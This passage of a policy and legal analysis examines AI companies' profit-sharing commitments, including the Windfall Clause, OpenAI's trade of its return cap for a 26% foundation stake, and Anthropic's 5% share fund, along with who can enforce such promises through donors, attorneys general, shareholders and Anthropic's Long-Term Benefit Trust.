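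This holds only if the clause takes the same share of the sale price as it would of later profits, and under the illustrative schedule it might not. Suppose a company sold promising technology for $1.2 trillion, 1% of world output. It would donate about $11 billion, less than 1% of the price. The buyer would owe nothing, even if it later earned trillions every year. A better draft would forbid a sale unless the buyer also accepted the clause, much as Google's patent pledge binds whoever buys the patents.

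Investors may also prefer companies that have not signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the distributor shares and letting the company sell new ones with a prior claim on the windfall. This would satisfy new investors but could leave the distributor with almost nothing. Suppose the clause covers a company's first 100 shares, and the company then issues 900 shares that rank ahead of it or fall outside it. At most a tenth of the profits would still be subject to the clause. The distributor could insist on a fixed share that new issues cannot reduce, but new investors would then bear part of the cost again. Giving shares instead of cash can therefore shift the cost of the donation but not remove it.

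Antitrust law could also be an obstacle, since competitors would be agreeing about their future profits. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has accepted that companies can cooperate on social responsibility without harming competition. A clause that pays charities is more likely to be approved than one that compensates the losing companies, which would look more like a cartel. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that antitrust enforcement could replace the clause, because American law does not forbid a monopoly gained without anticompetitive conduct.

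Finally, a company this rich might bribe or threaten officials, or ignore a ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making the company pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. They admit that the clause depends on the rule of law surviving, which no contract can guarantee.

### Taxes and ownership as alternatives

A government could instead tax the windfall. It can compel payment, and voters can hold it accountable for its spending. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) conceded that taxation might be better overall. Their main argument for the clause is that it could benefit people worldwide, whereas a country that taxes its own AI companies will mostly spend the money on its own citizens. They also thought that a few companies would be easier to persuade than a political majority,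 and that a tax would be harder to pass once the companies were rich enough to fight it. A company might also prefer to donate because donating earns it more goodwill than paying a tax.

The 2020 report suggests that a well-designed global tax should replace payments under the clause, and that an independent body could decide whether a particular tax qualifies.

The claim that companies are easier to persuade looks weaker in 2026, because politicians are now discussing compulsory sharing, although none of this guarantees a law. Chow (2026), in *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*, reported in July that the American president had raised the idea of payments or benefits from AI companies, with few details. Senator Mark Kelly's office has proposed an AI Horizon Fund that the industry would pay for. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a tax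 on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, according to Cellini (2026), in *A Share of the Rent*.

Both a profits tax and the clause may bring in money too late to compensate workers who lose out to AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which a monopolist sells AI that replaces some workers. Just after companies start to adopt AI, those workers' losses grow in proportion to the improvement in AI, while the monopolist's profits grow roughly with its square, so the profits are at first much smaller than the losses. A tax on the profits alone cannot compensate the workers until AI has become much more productive. The clause would take even longer, because it collects little until one company earns 1% of world output.

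Governments could collect money earlier by selling permits to build computing power and robots, then pay out the revenue to citizens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that companies would find this harder to avoid than a tax, because they would pay before they built anything. A small group would still own the machines. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the law earmark any revenue meant for particular people, as California did with part of its tobacco tax in 2016.

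The other alternative is to distribute ownership beforehand. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and give people dividends and votes. The fund would start working immediately, so a company would get used to it long before the sums became huge. It would also give people some control over AI as well as money, whereas the clause leaves control with the company.

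They thought such a fund would be less practical. Buying large stakes would be extremely expensive, and boards often have defences that block a buyer who acquires more than 10% to 15% of the shares. Alphabet's ownership structure would make it impossible to buy a meaningful stake. Companies would also resist more, because the cost to them would be certain and immediate.

That immediate cost also makes early ownership more credible, because a company that has only signed the clause can still refuse to pay when the money is due. As a middle option, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving a nonprofit bonds that turn into shares if the company earns a windfall. The company would issue the bonds at the start, so the nonprofit would have a financial claim to enforce, and the expected cost would stay low.

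### Whether anyone has signed

No AI developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI helped fund the 2020 report, and for some years it capped its investors' returns on a similar principle. Anthropic committed shares to a fund instead.

Work on the contract itself has slowed. The law student who studied the remedies had planned to cover seven countries with legal systems like England's but shelved the project in 2023.

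The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes an organization that would manage donated windfalls on behalf of all humanity. It would pay a basic income to the poorest people first and raise the level as more money came in. The same organization's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents policies for responding to economic disruption from AI and offers to help countries write their own plans. These proposals are mainly for governments, which can act without a developer's agreement.

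## Company shares set aside for the public

For more than six years, OpenAI's ownership terms limited what investors could earn and promised the rest to a nonprofit. In 2025 the nonprofit gave up that claim in exchange for shares. A year later, Anthropic set aside shares in a fund that it still owns.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders wanted to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", so nobody owned shares in it. They announced that backers had committed $1 billion. In 2024 OpenAI said it had raised less than $45 million in donations from Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued over its change of direction, and more than $90 million from other donors. Together, these come to roughly 13% of the announced sum.

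Donations on that scale could not pay for the computers OpenAI wanted, so in March 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but limited their returns. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, or $1 billion on $10 million. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors. Anything above the limits would belong to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company.

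Investors had accepted the cap as a term of their investment, so it was more than an announcement. But the public was not a party to the deal, and the nonprofit could either insist on the cap or agree to loosen it. Press reports in 2023 described new terms under which the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 620 times after ten years and 147,000 times after forty.

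Some later investors wanted the structure replaced. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the sum would have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in May 2025 that the cap on investors' returns had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did, because many companies were now competing. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most work as well as people.) He had a point, because competition could keep profits too low for investors to reach the cap, leaving no excess for the nonprofit. But in that case the cap would not reduce investors' returns, and they would have little reason to press for its removal. Some of them probably saw a real chance of reaching it, though they may only have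 wanted ordinary shares, which are easier to value and sell.

OpenAI's nonprofit could release investors from the cap on their returns, as the third party in Schelling's house sale could release the buyer for a fee. It did so in return for about 26% of the company and a right to more shares later. The deal closed in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company, which became a public benefit corporation.

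### A cap or a fixed stake

The nonprofit exchanged its claim on the company's value above a cap for a 26% stake. Let V be everything the company will ever pay its owners, and K the most that investors and employees could receive under the cap. The nonprofit gets V − K under the cap, or nothing if V is below K. With the stake it gets 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V = K/0.74.

OpenAI never published K, the limit on investors' total returns. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion with returns capped at 100 times that amount, making K $1 trillion, and the company issues no new shares.

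| Company's value | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The stake is worth more in every ordinary future, but the cap is worth far more if AI makes the company richer than any company before it. People who worried about a few owners capturing the gains from transformative AI had that second case in mind.

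Whether the cap or the stake was the better deal depends on how likely the company is to become extremely valuable. If it had a 90% chance of ending up worth $1 trillion and a 10% chance of $20 trillion, the nonprofit would receive an average of $1.9 trillion under the cap and about $750 billion from the stake. On these invented numbers, the exchange cost the public more than half of the money it could expect, provided that the cap would have held.

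But if OpenAI were worth $20 trillion, replacing the cap with the stake would make investors and employees $13.8 trillion better off, more than any lawsuit or loss of reputation is likely to cost them. The stake was worth more to the public than the cap if the cap had less than a 40% chance of surviving until the company reached that value. Those chances look poor, because OpenAI dropped the cap when investors valued the company at about $500 billion, far below the value at which keeping it would have been hardest.

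The stake can also shrink. If OpenAI sold new shares amounting to a fifth of the enlarged company, the foundation's 26% would become 20.8%, although the company would have the new money. The foundation would receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would restore some of what the nonprofit lost in the highest-value outcomes. OpenAI did not say how many shares this would be when it announced the deal.

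### What the foundation holds and spends

According to EconoTimes, the foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The foundation granted about $41 million to more than 200 organizations that year, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 of its interest in OpenAI.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation had held its shares for only two months and could not sell them on a stock exchange. Its announced plans are larger. When the restructuring closed, it committed $25 billion to health and to protection against the risks of AI, without giving a date. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the foundation said in March 2026 it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. That minimum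 is 0.6% of its $167 billion holding. American private foundations must pay out at least 5% a year, which here would be more than $8 billion, but the rule does not cover public charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit has classed itself as one.

The OpenAI Foundation's website lists three initial priorities: life sciences and curing diseases, resilience to AI's risks, and civil society. In September 2026 the foundation announced work on voice technology, public health data and forecasts for small farmers. Lost jobs are the main harm that people expect shared AI wealth to repair. The foundation had also named jobs and economic impact in March, but they are not among the three priorities.

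The foundation owns its shares outright, and neither OpenAI's investors nor its managers can take them back, but its independence from the company is less certain. Most of its directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring closed, so largely the same people decide how fast OpenAI grows and how fast the foundation sells shares to make grants. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, and the foundation will then find it harder to attribute slow spending to the difficulty of selling them.

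### Anthropic's 5%

When Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October 2026, its plan to contribute 5% of its shares still needed stockholders' approval. In its filing for an initial public offering (IPO) eight days later, quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had contributed 846,840,960 shares. This was 5% of its total at the end of June, including shares that employees and others had a right to receive. It did not mention a vote, but stockholders may have approved the contribution in the meantime, since Delaware law generally lets them do so in writing without a meeting.

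The shares sold for $83 each in November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At that price, the fund's holding was worth about $70 billion.

So far, Anthropic has only moved the shares to its own subsidiary. Anthropic noted that it does not count them as outstanding while the subsidiary holds them, so the contribution has not changed its accounts. The board decides what the fund distributes until it approves a governance structure, and it may donate, transfer or sell the shares. Because Anthropic is the fund's only owner, the board could in principle have the fund return the money to the company, unless the rules it adopts forbid this.

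The fund can grow. The board may add up to 2% each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone, starting from the IPO price. The first milestone is therefore $124.50. The price must have closed above it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, so a brief spike does not count, and the board cannot act before the spring of 2027. If it took every step in full and issued no other shares, the fund's part of the company after n steps would be

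1 − 0.95/1.02ⁿ.

After five steps, when the price had risen about 7.6-fold, the fund would own 14%. The stake held by OpenAI's foundation shrinks whenever the company issues shares to others, whereas the stake held by Anthropic's fund could grow as the company becomes more valuable. A growing stake is the right approach for sharing extreme profits. But at the first milestone, 2% of the company would be worth more than $40 billion. Issuing those shares would come at the other shareholders' expense, and the board could decline to do it without breaking a promise.

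### Spending, disclosure and the small print

Anthropic said it chose a limited liability company (LLC) rather than a charity so that it could adjust how it gives. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and Anthropic named workers who lose out to AI as an example of people the fund might help.

Anthropic's fund is an LLC, so it has no minimum payout, and the board can choose to distribute nothing for as long as it likes. A private foundation with $70 billion would have to distribute about $3.5 billion a year and disclose more. Mittendorf told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that an LLC can make payments to individuals that a charity could not, but that this creates a "gray area" because it is harder to tell how the public benefits. Anthropic gets no tax deduction until it moves shares to a public charity, which gives it some reason to complete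 the gift.

Anthropic will disclose some things anyway. A listed company has to report important facts about its subsidiaries to investors. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years on its stated purpose, and Anthropic has promised to do so annually and in public. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, wrote in the foreword to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that "we owe the public an honest accounting". The report includes a commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic also promised in October to publish the fund's governance rules in the coming months.

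Moderna's pledge failed to bind it in England partly because of a notice about forward-looking statements. The 1995 American law behind such notices protects only companies that already file public reports, and it excludes statements made in connection with an IPO. Anthropic therefore could not have used that protection for its announcement or its filing in October. A judge could still treat a disclaimer as a sign of what the company meant, as Mr Justice Richards did. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has a warning on its cover that the information "is not complete and may be changed", but every draft prospectus carries that warning.

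The wording about the fund matters more, because Anthropic wrote that any future contributions are at the board's discretion. A court would not need a general notice to conclude that the company had promised nothing beyond the first 5%. Now that it is listed, Anthropic can also attach a protected notice to what it publishes about the fund, including the governance rules, where the notice would probably be in the last paragraph.

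Investors can sue over false statements in a registration statement, so Anthropic had a strong reason to describe the contribution accurately in its filing. But investors are unlikely to complain if the fund gives away less, because that would make them richer.

### Arguments over the pledge

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of trying to win public favour "while still holding control and resisting disclosure". The timing supports his claim about public favour. Rao (2026) noted in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that Anthropic was preparing a record IPO while the public was turning against AI. If goodwill at the IPO was a motive, the company has already benefited, though it has not yet named a recipient.

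Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, was more welcoming because he thought some billionaires were playing down the importance of giving. He wanted the fund to support nonprofits that already work well, and warned against the arrogance of earlier technology magnates who assumed that success in business had made them wise donors. He was hopeful but wanted to see evidence first.

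By announcing the fund before it went public, Anthropic also removed one reason for a future board to back out. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, said the announcement helped investors "know what they're buying". Those who bought in November knew that 5% was set aside and that the board could add more, and the price presumably reflected this. They would struggle to argue later that the directors had given away money that shareholders were counting on. A company that announced such a fund after going public would face much angrier shareholders.

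Anthropic also contrasted the fund with the escalating share awards that technology companies often give their executives, and said it was "instead directing that equity to the public benefit". The comparison flatters the company a little, because executives own their shares once they vest, while the public does not yet own any of Anthropic's.

The best argument for the LLC is flexibility, since nobody knows whether displaced workers will need cash, training or something else, and a charity might be unable to provide what they need. But the fund could be just as flexible if Anthropic did not own it. Anthropic could give the shares to an independent trust or company with the power to pay individuals, and appoint people to run it who do not answer to the board. Keeping ownership also leaves Anthropic free to change its mind.

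### The founders' pledges

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good once other pledges are included. About 15 percentage points come from two older sources, and Anthropic has not said how much comes from each. Its seven co-founders pledged to donate 80% of their equity when they started the company, and about half the employees have pledged shares that the company matches. The matching programme cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses. Companies usually record such an expense only when they have given something away or owe it, so Anthropic has already given or owes at least part of the match.

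The founders' promise is less clearly defined. Fortune (2026) reported in June that they had pledged 80% of their wealth, while the company's announcement refers to their equity holdings. The two are probably almost the same today, but they could diverge if a founder sold shares and invested the money elsewhere. The founders have not published a deadline, a list of recipients or a signed agreement, so no charity can identify a sum it is owed.

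The closest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Its signers, who are very rich, promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, in their lifetimes or in their wills. Its organizers describe it as a moral commitment rather than a legal contract. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), by the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that favours higher taxes on the rich, reports that 57 American individuals and couples signed in the first year. Only one living couple among them, John and Laura Arnold, had given away enough to fulfil the pledge. Of 22 American signers who had died, eight had fulfilled it. The 32 original signers who were still billionaires had become 166% richer since 2010, after inflation.

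Living signers haven't broken the pledge, because it has no deadline, though critics have read these figures as a failure. The signers who have died are better evidence, since a will is the last chance to keep the promise, and 14 of the 22 didn't. That is a poor rate for people who volunteered, promised in public and could have kept the promise at no cost while they were alive. The sample is small, however, and the estimate depends on what the researchers could learn about private estates. Much of the money that signers did give went to foundations that they or their families control, which need to pay out only 5% a year.

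Anthropic's founders promised a larger fraction, and most of it is in Anthropic shares. Directors and senior officers of listed American companies must report gifts of their shares within two business days, so the public can see when Dario and Daniela Amodei give shares away. This makes R, the harm to reputation from not giving, slightly higher for them than for a typical Giving Pledge signer.

Anthropic's founders can also give away most of their equity without losing their voting power. Through a jointly owned company, they hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that they keep these votes if they donate 80% of their equity, but lose them once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Founders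 often hold on to shares to keep control, and Anthropic's no longer need to, which makes their pledge easier to keep. Because the votes stay with the founders, the recipients will get money but almost no say in what Anthropic does.

Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012. In October 2026 he promised to donate some of his shares in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, but he did not give terms that would let anyone check whether he keeps the promise.

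### Shares for citizens and governments

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a much broader kind of public ownership: a Public Wealth Fund that would own a mix of long-term assets, including stakes in AI companies and in businesses that adopt the technology. The fund could pay returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares. Because the fund would be diversified, those returns would depend less on which developer succeeds.

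In its paper, OpenAI did not specify how the fund would be financed or offer any of its own shares. It recommended that a government create the fund, which does not commit OpenAI to anything. If Congress used taxpayers' money, the public would be paying market prices for its share of AI.

Legal ownership would not guarantee that citizens got paid. Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue in a state fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which cut each resident's payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital, but the state weighs the dividend against schools and roads in each year's budget. A government with a national AI fund would face a larger temptation to spend the dividend money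 elsewhere, and could resist it only if the law fixed the payments as well as the ownership.

OpenAI privately offered the US government 5% of its shares to win the Trump administration's support, according to UNN's *OpenAI пропонує передати адміністрації Трампа 5% акцій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a July Financial Times report. The discussions covered a fund to distribute the benefits. At OpenAI's March valuation of about $852 billion, the stake would be worth nearly $43 billion.

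The idea is plausible, since in August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already awarded. A government can also enforce such a commitment more easily than the public at large, because it can sign a contract, hold the shares and sue.

The problem is that OpenAI might get weaker regulation in return. A government that owns 5% of a developer loses $5 billion whenever a new safety rule or antitrust case reduces the company's value by $100 billion. Weaker regulation could harm Americans even if they received a dividend. People in other countries would face the weaker regulation without the dividend, even though OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity.

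Some politicians want to require AI companies to contribute shares instead of waiting for them to offer. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US sovereign wealth fund in June, and that his bill would make the largest AI companies pay a tax in stock. Such a tax would not depend on companies keeping their promises, though a later Congress could repeal it.

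### Which shares have changed hands

The table sorts these arrangements by how far each has progressed. A completed transfer has already reached a recipient that the giver does not control. A binding obligation gives someone a legal claim, even if payment is due later or depends on an event. All other arrangements are classed as announcements, even if they are sincere.

| Arrangement | Status | What remains open |
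|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charitable purpose, 2015 | Binding obligation on the nonprofit | Who may enforce it |
| OpenAI's cap on returns, 2019 | Binding obligation, ended in 2025 | Nothing |
| The foundation's shares in OpenAI | Completed transfer | Directors shared with the company; pace of spending |
| The foundation's right to more shares | Binding obligation | Whether the price rises tenfold |
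| The foundation's $1 billion and $25 billion plans | Announcement | Most recipients; dates for the larger sum |
| Anthropic's first 5% | Announcement, with the shares in its own subsidiary | An independent owner; governance rules |
| Anthropic's 2% steps | Announcement | The board's decision each time |
| Anthropic's match of employees' gifts | Probably binding in part | How many shares have reached charities |
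| The founders' 80% | Announcement | Recipients and dates |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Announcement | Financing and legislation |
| OpenAI's 5% for the US government | Reported offer | Whether the government accepts |

The OpenAI Foundation's shares are by far the largest completed transfer. The foundation received them in exchange for ending the cap on investors' returns, so they are not a new gift on top of what OpenAI had already promised. OpenAI's investors accepted the exchange because the nonprofit held a legal claim they needed it to give up. Nobody outside Anthropic has such a claim on its fund. Anthropic's board could create one by transferring the shares to an independent owner, which would cost least if done before they are worth much more than $70 billion.

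## Who can enforce an AI developer's promise

Hardly any of the people whom AI developers promise to benefit could sue them. In the condition G ≤ pL + R, p is the chance that a court enforces a promise. For a court to enforce a promise to the public, somebody must have the right to sue, want to sue, do so in time, and win. If each of these had a 70% chance, p would be only 24%. A threat of $150 billion in damages would then deter a company about as much as a certain loss of $36 billion.

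| Possible enforcer | What they can challenge | What they could win | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | Use of a gift for the wrong purpose | Money returned to charity, or a change in the charity's structure | Most have no right to sue after giving |
| State attorneys general | Misuse of a charity's assets | Court orders, repayment to the charity, removal of directors | Limited staff and other priorities |
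| Shareholders of a public benefit corporation | Directors' failure to weigh the public purpose | A court order | They may lose money by winning |
| Trustees who elect directors | The directors' conduct | New directors | Others may be able to change the trustees' powers |
| Members of the public | Mainly misleading statements to customers | A corrected statement or a refund | They usually need a loss of their own |

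### Donors and *Musk v. Altman*

In many American states, a donor who has completed a gift cannot sue over how the charity uses it. In 1997 Connecticut's supreme court ruled that a foundation could not sue the University of Bridgeport over money it had given for nursing scholarships. The university had closed its nursing school, but the foundation had no right to sue because it had not reserved one when it made the gift. A donor has a better claim if the gift created a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use assets only for the charitable purpose of the gift.

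Elon Musk made that claim against OpenAI. He had donated $38 million to the nonprofit and left its board in February 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI and its co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in a federal court in California, accusing them of moving the charity's technology and staff into a for-profit company and enriching themselves. He also accused Microsoft, a large investor, of helping them. He wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

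Musk had to show that his gifts came with a specific purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes the 2015 messages his lawyers relied on. Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, and Musk replied that they first had to discuss governance. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. OpenAI's lawyers argued that this was too loose to create a trust. A signed agreement stating the purpose and giving Musk the right to enforce it would have avoided much of the argument.

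The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May, an advisory jury of nine took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the claim, so it had to have arisen after 5 August 2021. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

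The court therefore never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unfairly. It also never decided how much of OpenAI's value belonged to the charity. Musk's expert, who had traced $134 billion of that value to Musk's donations, had been testifying for an hour when the jury returned. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict substantive because the jury had found that Musk held back his claims to use against a competitor. The finding on timing counts against Musk, but it would not help OpenAI against an enforcer who sued in time.

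The time limit for suing is a particular problem when a company abandons a promise in stages. OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, stopped publishing its best models, and loosened its limits on investors' returns in 2023. A donor who sued in 2019 would have struggled to show much harm, but one who waited until the harm was obvious risked missing the deadline.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would find it difficult, because when his claim arose was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Winning would probably get him only another trial of the questions the first one left open. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, Murray and Andhov (2026) conclude that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules that govern nonprofits. Musk was about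 as well placed to sue as a donor could be. He had given tens of millions of dollars, helped found the organization, kept the messages and could afford any lawyer. He also owned a competitor, which gave him a reason to sue and made it easy for OpenAI to question his motives.

### The attorneys general

A state attorney general supervises charities on the public's behalf and can sue them without having donated. California's attorney general has ten years to bring a claim over charitable assets, while Musk had three, so the office could have sued over the events of 2019 as late as 2029. In 2025, it declined to join Musk's lawsuit because it doubted that the suit served the public interest, and negotiated with OpenAI instead.

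The attorneys general could bargain because OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring. In December 2024 the company had proposed that its nonprofit give up control. Former employees, academics and charities wrote to the two offices to object, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, citing its talks with both. The Delaware attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said in October 2025 that she would not object to the revised plan, on these conditions:

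- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, at first the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He may observe the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
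- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, must not be directors of the company.
- The nonprofit has access to the company's models, research and staff.
- The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum with OpenAI on similar terms. The company also agreed to stay in California and to keep working to reduce risks to teenagers.

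Outsiders can check several of these conditions, such as the number of separate directors. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to meet that condition, and Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September. If he stays off the company's board, he and Kolter will be two separate directors. The safety committee's power is harder to judge. It is not known to have stopped a release, which may mean that it is weak or that it has had no reason to act.

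The conditions protect the nonprofit's control and the safety of the models, but they do not require the foundation to give away any particular amount or to help people outside the United States. The foundation still has a general duty to pursue its charitable mission, so an attorney general could sue if it spent almost nothing for years. A judge would then have to decide whether it was spending too slowly, without a required amount to go by.

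Attorneys general also answer to voters in their own states. Keeping OpenAI's headquarters in California helps the state's jobs and tax revenue but does nothing for a farmer in Kenya. Delaware gets a large part of its budget from companies that incorporate there, so it has a reason to avoid a reputation as a harsh regulator. Even so, the two states' attorneys general won more from OpenAI in a year of negotiation than Musk did in court, because they could have delayed a deal that billions of dollars of investment depended on. They will not have that advantage again unless OpenAI needs something else from them.

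### Shareholders of a public benefit corporation

The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh shareholders' returns, the company's stated public purpose, and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

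Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made it much easier for shareholders to sue. Before the listing, a shareholder needed two percent of the shares, which would have cost about $28 billion at the offering price of $83. Now about 24,100 shares are enough. They would cost about $2 million at that price, which a charity or a pension fund could afford.

A suit would still be difficult to win. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that some person of sound judgment might approve. A board that kept most of the company's profits to build safer models would easily pass that test. No Delaware court is known to have found that directors breached the duty. If a suit did succeed, the court would normally order the board to reconsider, without requiring any payment to the public. Shareholders who forced the company to give away more would be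 giving away their own money, so only those who cared about the mission would want to sue. OpenAI's largest such shareholder is its own foundation, whose board overlaps with the company's.

A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Delaware once required approval from 90% of the shares for a company to become one, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough to adopt or drop the status, unless the company's charter requires more.

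Musk's own AI company shows how little notice the public may get. He founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the same form, with the stated aim of benefiting society and the environment. By May 2024, a little over two months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission, xAI had dropped the status without announcing it. The change became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from state records. A shareholder could have objected, but the shareholders were Musk and investors he had chosen. During the trial, Gonzalez Rogers called it ironic that Musk was building a for-profit company in the same field.

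Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor, compared Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry. Google's parent is an ordinary company, OpenAI has changed form twice, and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. Lévesque concluded that all three settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money because they need so much capital. Three companies are too few to separate the effect of their structures from that of their need for capital. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done as an ordinary company, though it might not have had a nonprofit to compensate with 26% of its shares.

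Stock-market listings create new ways to influence a company, including shareholder activism, according to Lévesque (2026) in *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the report. Investors can propose resolutions, vote against directors and question managers in public. At Anthropic, the votes will achieve little, because holders of the shares on sale "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (company filing, quoted by Lichtenberg). A large vote against the company could still embarrass it, which would raise R.

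Securities law is the other means of enforcement. A listed company that makes false statements to investors can owe them damages, and it must disclose far more than private companies do. Activists can use those disclosures to check its promises. But courts rarely punish vague statements. Investors in Goldman Sachs spent more than a decade suing over phrases such as "integrity and honesty", and in 2023 an appeals court ended their class action because the phrases were too generic to have affected the share price. A claim to "benefit humanity" would probably fare no better. Any damages would also go to investors, who would usually have gained from a company's broken promise to share.

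### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023 Anthropic argued that public benefit status is not enough. The status permits directors to consider the public, but only shareholders can elect, remove and sue them. People who bear the wider harms of AI have no contract with the company, unlike customers and suppliers, who can bargain with it over price. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and hold special Class T shares that let them elect directors. They gained this power in stages, starting with one seat out of five.

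The trust now elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. In October 2026 the trustees were the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the security expert Richard Fontaine, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity. One place was vacant. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company.

Under the October filing, the trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can stop some decisions. The charter in force before the sale seems to have given it less power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong,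 says the trust had a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a very capable model, but would have had to stop them through its directors.

If Anthropic's board left the fund that holds 5% of the company's shares untouched for ten years, the trustees could replace a majority of the directors with people who would spend it. No one else has as direct a remedy. But the trustees could not sue for the money on the public's behalf, because the fund belongs to the company.

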